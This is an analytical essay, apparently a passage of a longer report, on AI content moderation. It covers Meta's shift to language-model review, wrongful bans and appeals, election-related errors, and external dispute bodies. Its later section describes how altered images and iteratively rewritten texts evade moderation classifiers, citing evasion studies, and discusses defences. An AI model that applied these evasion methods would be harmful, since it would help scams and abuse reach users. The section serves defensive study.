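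By June, about half of the Meta review requests that would otherwise have gone to people went to large language models, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Wallace summarises. This is not half of all moderation decisions, since software was already making many of those alone. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more of the requests in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), citing the same reporting, adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

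Meta's main evidence for the new systems is two averages from its latest tests, which it said showed 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more actual violations found. The company gave these figures in a statement to *The Guardian*, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Suppose human reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100. On a simple reading of the claim, the models would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87, a modest improvement that would raise precision from 91% to 93%. In its statement, Meta did not give the underlying error rates, break the results down by language or type of violation, or explain who decided which verdicts were mistakes.

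Even if the averages are right, they don't show that a model can replace a person as a second opinion. Suppose one model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every user appeals. A human reviewer might reverse 700 of the removals, because people tend to make mistakes on different posts from the model. A second model with similar training and the same information might reverse only 200. The second model could be better than the person at judging a random post but much worse on these 1,000. A test of appeals therefore has to use posts that the first system got wrong.

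Some employees had warned by June that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes others as telling *The Guardian* in November that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams" and that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. According to Harrison Dupré, staff said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee seeking help with a problem found that Meta had disbanded the teams responsible. Another said that even users who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach a person who could fix a difficult case.

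These employees gave no error counts, and they may judge the replacement harshly because their colleagues lost their jobs. But they are well placed to know whether anyone is left to handle difficult cases. Their account and Meta's figures could also both be true. If the new models do better on millions of routine posts and worse on a few thousand ambiguous ones, average accuracy improves, but people with the hardest cases have fewer ways to get help.

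Keeping more human reviewers also puts more people at risk of trauma. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that constant exposure to the worst material traumatises human moderators, whereas AI moderation traumatises nobody. This is a good reason to automate the first look at graphic images, but a weaker reason to automate an appeal about a teacher's business account, which may contain nothing disturbing.

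### Bans that survived an appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, takes her case from an investigation by *The New York Times* and describes the refusal as automated. A petition with more than 60,000 signatures calls on Meta to give reasons for its bans and to have people review appeals.

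Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is correct, the bans are not evidence for or against the new language models. His reply also doesn't explain why the appeals failed. The review that followed each ban should have caught the mistake, whichever tool made it.

In March, Meta promised that people would have "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Constantin's claim that Meta said AI would handle appeals goes further than the announcement. Under Meta's wording, software could still reject most appeals and pass a few to people. Meta could make the promise clearer by specifying which appeals a person reads, and whether that person can see the account's posts and the user's explanation.

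Another case involved a different kind of mistake. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, a classifier could have been right about the posts while Meta was wrong about who was responsible. Reviewing the images again would not have helped her, because a reviewer would have needed the login history and proof of her identity. She did send that proof, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

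A successful appeal may not last, because reversing one decision doesn't protect a user from another system that applies a different rule. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it a second time.

### Election cases and account security

On 17 October 2026, Meta took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a national day of events to encourage early voting. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and stayed down for roughly 90 minutes. The organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

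That evening, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency can trigger automated systems. The next day he gave a more specific cause, which Torff (2026) quotes in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*. He said that a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts, and that Meta's network security systems wrongly flagged this as bot traffic and took the account offline.

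If that explanation is right, the suspension was an account-security error. No classifier had flagged a protest post as a violation, so clearer written rules or better training labels would not have prevented it. A reviewer would have needed the traffic records and the authority to restore access immediately. Wallace reports that the coalition had also heard of early-voting posts that people could not open or share. If Meta did restrict those posts, Stone's explanation does not account for it.

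A person could have reviewed the case before the suspension. Under its "cross-check" programme, Meta can designate important civic organisations whose cases people review before the company acts. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why No Kings was not in the programme, and that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. Such a programme would not protect someone like Camille Hanson unless Meta had listed her business.

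The dispute in Brazil involved several kinds of error. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts, and that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" into "future president". The second complaint is about translation, not moderation. The Oversight Board attributed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to excessive enforcement of Meta's fraud rules, and said a team of expert reviewers should have handled them. Unlike the No Kings suspension, this was a mistake in applying rules, although it concerned accounts rather than the wording of a post.

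Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Wallace, citing the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*, reports that staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that it had been treated unfairly too. Prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Unequal errors don't prove intent, because a technical fault can affect one campaign more than another if the two advertise differently, but they are a reason to demand records of each restriction. The court had ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. By 3 November, the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

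A single software fault can cause thousands of wrongful bans. Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reports that a bug may have led to around 8,200 mistaken bans on the chat platform Discord by early July. The description suggests faulty software rather than a classifier that misjudged users. Testing a classifier on labelled posts could miss such a fault, because the classifier may give the right verdict while another part of the system bans the wrong person. The best remedy is also different, because once engineers find the bug, they can look for every account it affected and restore them together, without waiting for each user to appeal.

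### Disputes outside the company

Users in the European Union can take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Submitting a dispute is free. The Centre asks the platform for the content, and its staff decide, with reference to human rights, whether the platform followed its own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made 10,285 decisions.

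| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Posts removed | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Accounts suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The default figure for suspensions is an estimate from the other totals.)

The Centre issues a default decision in the user's favour, without judging the case, when the platform does not provide the content within 30 days. These rulings do not show whether the platform was right. Counting them with the reviewed cases would suggest that users won 88% of disputes, although the Centre examined the content in only 28% of disputes.

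Suspended users fared worst. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual group of cases. If platforms provided content more readily when they expected to win, the rate would be too low an estimate for all disputed suspensions.

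Like the reversal rates for complaints made to the platforms themselves, the 59% is not an overall error rate, because people don't dispute decisions at random. Let $e$ be the share of all removals that are wrong, and suppose that a wrong removal is $k$ times as likely as a correct one to reach the Centre and get a review. If the Centre always judges correctly, the share it overturns, $o$, satisfies

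$$\frac{o}{1-o} = k\times\frac{e}{1-e}$$

The share of removals that were wrong depends on both the overturn rate and $k$, which is how many times more likely users are to appeal a wrong removal than a correct one. An overturn rate of 52% would mean that 52% of all removals were wrong if $k$ were 1, about 5% if $k$ were 20, and about 1% if $k$ were 100. Nobody knows $k$, so the overturn rate alone can't show how often platforms make mistakes.

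The mix of cases also affects the average. About three-quarters of the reviewed decisions were to leave a post up, and about half of all reviewed decisions were to leave up alleged hate speech. Three civil society groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned 68% of those. These groups look for hateful posts that platforms have missed, so their cases are far from a random sample.

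The 59% also does not measure the accuracy of AI, because Appeals Centre Europe does not separate automated decisions from human ones. Most of the disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, concerned hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed. A post can therefore stay up because a model made a mistake, because a reviewer did, or because it was never reviewed.

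The reviewed cases are still good evidence that some mistakes get through every check inside a company. Meta removed an artistic nude by a photographer in Czechia even though both nipples were blurred, as its rules require. The photographer submitted the dispute in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026 after the Centre ruled against the company. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is far too slow for a protest or an election, and they are not binding. Platforms have to engage with the process in good faith, but the Centre knew of only a handful of cases from the three groups in which platforms had carried out its decision.

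### The Oversight Board on account bans

A ban can be correct even if the process behind it is poor. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was the Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close the account.

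However, Meta found the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there, and they escalated her complaints twice. After the first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her sexually. It identified the threats and banned the account only after the second. The Board suggested that a lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta failed to act earlier. Reviewers had to weigh factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", which could lead two people to opposite decisions on the same account. When users report an account, reviewers look at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, so they can miss evidence in older posts.

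Meta's public rules were no clearer. One page said that a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another said ten. Neither a model nor a reviewer can apply both versions, and a user with six strikes can't tell whether to expect the 30-day restriction.

Instagram also had no penalty between a restriction on live broadcasting and a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live. The Oversight Board proposed intermediate penalties, such as making an account read-only for a set time. These would be more proportionate and could also reduce the harm from errors. If a platform suspended a doubtful account while a person checked it, a user flagged by mistake would lose access for a while, but not years of contacts and photographs.

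More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms for submission. Many users wrote that they didn't know why Meta had banned them, or that they had been falsely accused of posting child exploitation material. Many believed that software had made every decision, including the one on appeal, though they couldn't see whether a person or software had read their appeals. The commenters aren't a random sample of banned users, so their comments can't show how common wrongful bans are, but they do show that Meta's notices left many people unable to tell what had happened.

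Under the Oversight Board's principles, all platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and users should still be able to read those reasons and appeal after losing the account. Users should also be able to explain their side in writing, so that someone like the shelter volunteer could supply the missing fact. The Board also wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", which is harder to apply because models can be confident and wrong. A platform could instead choose cases for human review by what the user stands to lose, and have a person read every appeal against a permanent ban.

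Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Its charter at the time did not allow it to take appeals from users who had lost their accounts, so a case like Camille Hanson's could reach the Board only if Meta referred it.

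## Content altered to escape detection

A dealer whose puppy advertisement has been taken down can keep changing and reposting it until one version gets through. A platform's error rate on ordinary posts is therefore a poor predictor of whether the dealer will succeed.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose every dealer's advertisement has 20 possible versions, and a person would recognise each of them as an animal sale. One classifier misses every version of 5% of the advertisements and catches every version of the rest. A second classifier misses one version of every advertisement. Both have the same average error, 5% of all versions. But if dealers try every version, 5% of advertisements get past the first classifier and all of them get past the second.

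The worst-case error is the share of advertisements with at least one version that gets through. With $k$ equally common versions of each advertisement and an average miss rate of $p$, the worst-case rate $w$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$p \le w \le \min(1,\,kp)$$

A random sample of posts gives an estimate of $p$ but not of $w$. Basic conformal risk control has the same limit because it assumes that posts are exchangeable.

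Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that a detector needs to perform well both on average and in the worst case. In three earlier studies they summarise, 16% to 91% of altered texts fooled the classifier, depending on the classifier and the kind of alteration.

### Twenty tries

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

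$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 5% chance per try and 20 tries, this is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some advertisements are easy to recognise in any version. Suppose half of them have a 1% chance of getting through on each try and the other half have a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but only 52% would get through within 20 tries. Feedback can have the opposite effect. If the dealer started with a 5% chance and learned enough from each removal to raise it by one percentage point, he would succeed within 20 tries about 96% of the time. The platform can learn from his attempts too, so his chance may also fall from one try to the next.

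### Three image-moderation services

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) tested commercial image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services flagged between 91% and 98.5% of 1,000 pornographic images. The researchers then applied seven simple alterations that required no knowledge of the services, and counted how many previously flagged images each service now passed.

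Three of the alterations had a fixed strength. They removed the flag from between 1% and 8% of images in eight of the nine combinations of service and alteration, and from 44% in the ninth. The other four alterations could vary in strength, so the researchers compared them at set levels of similarity to the original, where a score of 1 means identical. With a minimum similarity of 0.6, one alteration removed the flag from 30% to 46% of images, depending on the service.

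The fixed alterations caused OpenAI's service to stop flagging 1% to 8% of the pornographic images, but 16% to 35% of a more varied set showing sexual content, violence or self-harm. In Hateful Memes, the service had originally flagged only 12% of the memes, and the alterations removed the flag from 14% to 21% of those. The service's hate category does not cover images, and many of the flagged memes may have been close to the threshold, where a small change can reverse the verdict. Some of the flags may also have been false alarms, because the study used each service's first verdict as its starting point instead of human labels.

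The researchers also looked for the weakest setting that changed OpenAI's verdict on each pornographic image, this time without limiting how far the altered image could differ from the original. Each of the four adjustable alterations removed the flag from at least 86% of the images at some setting, and two removed it from nearly all. These figures are close to a worst case, but they probably include pictures too damaged for anyone to want to post.

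Alecci and colleagues report no results for altered versions of permitted images, so the study doesn't show whether the same changes cause false alarms. The study also tested each service alone, while a platform can check who posted an image, compare it with known material and respond to reports. These percentages are therefore not the share of altered images that would stay up on a platform.

### Text moderators and an opponent that learns

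*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts to evade moderation. It used 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them, covering fraud, pornography, abuse, spam and attempts to lure users elsewhere. Software rewrote the texts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's responses to improve its rewrites. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and a separate language model judged that the harmful meaning was still recognisable.

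Seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of the texts as originally written and 80.3% after 12 rounds, with final rates ranging from 73% to 89%. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. The worst-case rate could be higher, because the benchmark evaluates one shared approach for each group of similar texts rather than the most successful version of each text.

The size of the increase depends heavily on which model rewrites the text. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main rewriting model succeeded with 73% of texts. A second reached 40%, barely more than the 37% that Gemini missed with no rewriting. A third reached only 12%, mostly because it refused to help or produced harmless text. The 80% figure therefore reflects the rewriting model used as well as the moderators.

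The language model that judged whether rewrites kept their original meaning was also unreliable. People who checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation found harmful meaning in 84% of those the model had counted as successes and 77% of those it had rejected. Jian and colleagues reasonably consider their success rates more likely to be too low than too high.

Other limits of the test matter more for a platform. It included no permitted posts, so a moderator that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The original texts had all escaped moderation once already, so they were harder to detect than ordinary violations. The rewriting software also received the moderator's reasons after each attempt and never lost an account. A platform that tells users only which rule they broke gives evaders less information, but honest users need at least that much to appeal.

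### Evasion on live services

The texts in EvoHarmBench are evidence that disguised language gets past live moderation. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar posts the platforms caught. The seven models caught about 62% of the texts as written, so newer models could catch much of what the platforms' systems missed. It is unknown how many permitted posts they would also flag.

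Meta acknowledges in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) that scammers use deceptive framing that traditional detection struggles to catch. It reports that one of its new AI systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal log-in details, none of which any review team had caught before. An audit that relied on those teams to find missed violations would have left these attempts out of its recall estimate.

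Some scams involve public posts that contain nothing to detect. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* describes criminal groups that build trust with ordinary-looking content and commit the fraud elsewhere, so a classifier can correctly permit all of those posts without stopping the scam.

Detection can be slow to recover after content is altered to escape it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Many used fake or manipulated footage of public figures to promote investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk, but that it "remained largely unchanged" over four annual risk assessments, and that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements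 in large numbers.

This finding is preliminary, and Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to Associated Press reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). It concerns Meta's risk assessments and countermeasures, not the measured accuracy of a classifier. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. That count excludes the scam advertisements Meta missed, so it can't settle the dispute.

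Google reports a faster recovery from the same kind of scam. It assembled more than 100 experts, changed its rules so that it could suspend advertisers who promoted these scams, and permanently suspended over 700,000 accounts. Reports of these advertisements fell by 90% in 2024. Reports are an imperfect measure, since people don't report scams they don't recognise, and a yearly figure doesn't show how long the advertisements ran before the change. Still, a drop of that size suggests that suspending accounts worked, whether or not Google's software got better at recognising altered advertisements.

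Platforms have to keep adapting after they recover from one form of evasion. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* lists 35 rule updates in a single year, about one every ten days. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements that year, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. People may therefore have seen up to 83 million before Google removed them, and the percentage excludes any that Google never identified.

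### Making each try less likely to succeed

A platform can train its classifier on correctly labelled altered examples. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried this with two text classifiers on two datasets. They started with altered texts that had fooled the classifiers, so initial accuracy on these texts was close to zero. After retraining, the classifiers labelled 45% to 66% of them correctly.

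| Dataset and classifier | Altered texts correct after retraining | Ordinary texts correct before | Ordinary texts correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, BERT | 66% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa | 59% | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| Machine-written statements, BERT | 45% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Machine-written statements, RoBERTa | 59% | 86.2% | 86.5% |

Retraining did not reduce accuracy on the machine-written statements but reduced it sharply on the Wikipedia comments. The study does not report false-positive rates separately, but they can be bounded from the accuracy figures. Only 7.9% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, and the retrained RoBERTa misclassified about 16.4% of all comments. Even if it missed every toxic comment, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones. Before retraining, that rate was at most 6%.

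Switching off two of the internal components that the alterations exploited worked better on the Wikipedia comments. It corrected 66% to 73% of the verdicts on altered texts and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the machine-written statements, it corrected only about 30%. In both cases the alterations targeted the original classifiers, so the results don't show how well the repaired classifiers would handle new alterations designed to fool them.

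Training only on altered violations could encourage a model to flag anything unusual. Ahmed and colleagues therefore generated difficult examples for their advertising model that included both misleading advertisements that look honest and honest ones that look misleading. Ordinary moderation data is not enough to prevent evasion. After Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a live platform, rewritten texts evaded one model 89% of the time, down from 92%, and evaded the other two slightly more often than before.

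Another defence is to judge several versions of a post at once. Chai and colleagues have a language model reword each text $N$ times without changing its meaning, then average the detector's scores. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $\delta$ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold, they derive the bound

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\delta^2}$$

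Adding versions appears to push the error towards zero. But the derivation treats the scores as uncorrelated, and a detector that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the others. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+N\rho}{N+1}$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many versions the system uses. The bound also requires the expected score to be on the correct side of the threshold.

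Chai and colleagues also average over several detectors, and they report better accuracy on altered hate speech, rumours and extremist content. This takes more computation. With three detectors, checking a post and nine rewordings of it requires 30 verdicts, in addition to the work of writing the rewordings.

A second moderation model from another company gives some protection. In EvoHarmBench, rewrites tuned against one model succeeded 72% to 77% of the time against that model and 49% to 55% of the time against others. Someone who could test rewrites against both models would probably succeed more often.

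### Allowing fewer tries

Once a reviewer has judged one version of a picture, a perceptual hash can catch its near-copies, which leaves the uploader fewer useful tries. If a dealer makes 20 versions of a picture and each has a 5% chance of getting past moderation, his chance of getting at least one through is 64%. If those versions fall into four groups of near-copies, and one removal blocks a whole group, he has only four useful tries and his chance falls to 19%.

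Looser matching catches more copies but also flags more harmless posts. The same problem arises when a system matches patterns instead of files. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a study of live moderation data, gives examples in which giving a model rules drawn from past cases led it to flag harmless posts.

A platform can also limit the number of tries directly. If it closes an account after three removals, a dealer whose posts each have a 5% chance of getting through has only a 14% chance of getting one through before the account closes. But if the system wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts, an honest user who makes 300 posts would lose three on average. Removals should therefore stop counting after a set time, or a person should check them before the account closes.

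The limit also fails if the dealer can open new accounts. With ten accounts and three tries on each, his chance rises to 79%. This is why the European Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, and why Google treats advertiser verification as a separate layer of defence.

Data about an account can reveal that its owner is evading moderation even when each post looks harmless. Google's models use an account's age, behaviour and campaign patterns, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*. *ROBAD* (2025) classifies users by their whole sequence of posts, and was more robust than rival methods when researchers added a post designed to mislead the classifier.

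Wrongful account suspensions are expensive for businesses because they stop all their advertising. PPC Land reports that Google's wrongful suspensions fell by 80% in 2025 and that Google now resolves 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours. Stronger enforcement against accounts therefore need not mean more wrongful suspensions, but without a published starting figure, readers can't tell how many remain.

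### Limiting the harm of a miss

A platform that uses human review for posts that spread widely accepts that some violations will get through. If a reviewer checks each post when it reaches 1,000 views, recognises a violation and acts at once, a violation that would have reached 100,000 people loses about 99% of its audience. If one post in 1,000 reaches 1,000 views, the platform needs 1,000 reviews for every million posts.

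This works best for a single post that goes viral. Millions of scam advertisements with billions of impressions in total could average only about a thousand each, and many would never reach the limit. The platform would have to add up the impressions of similar posts or linked accounts, which again depends on recognising that they belong together.
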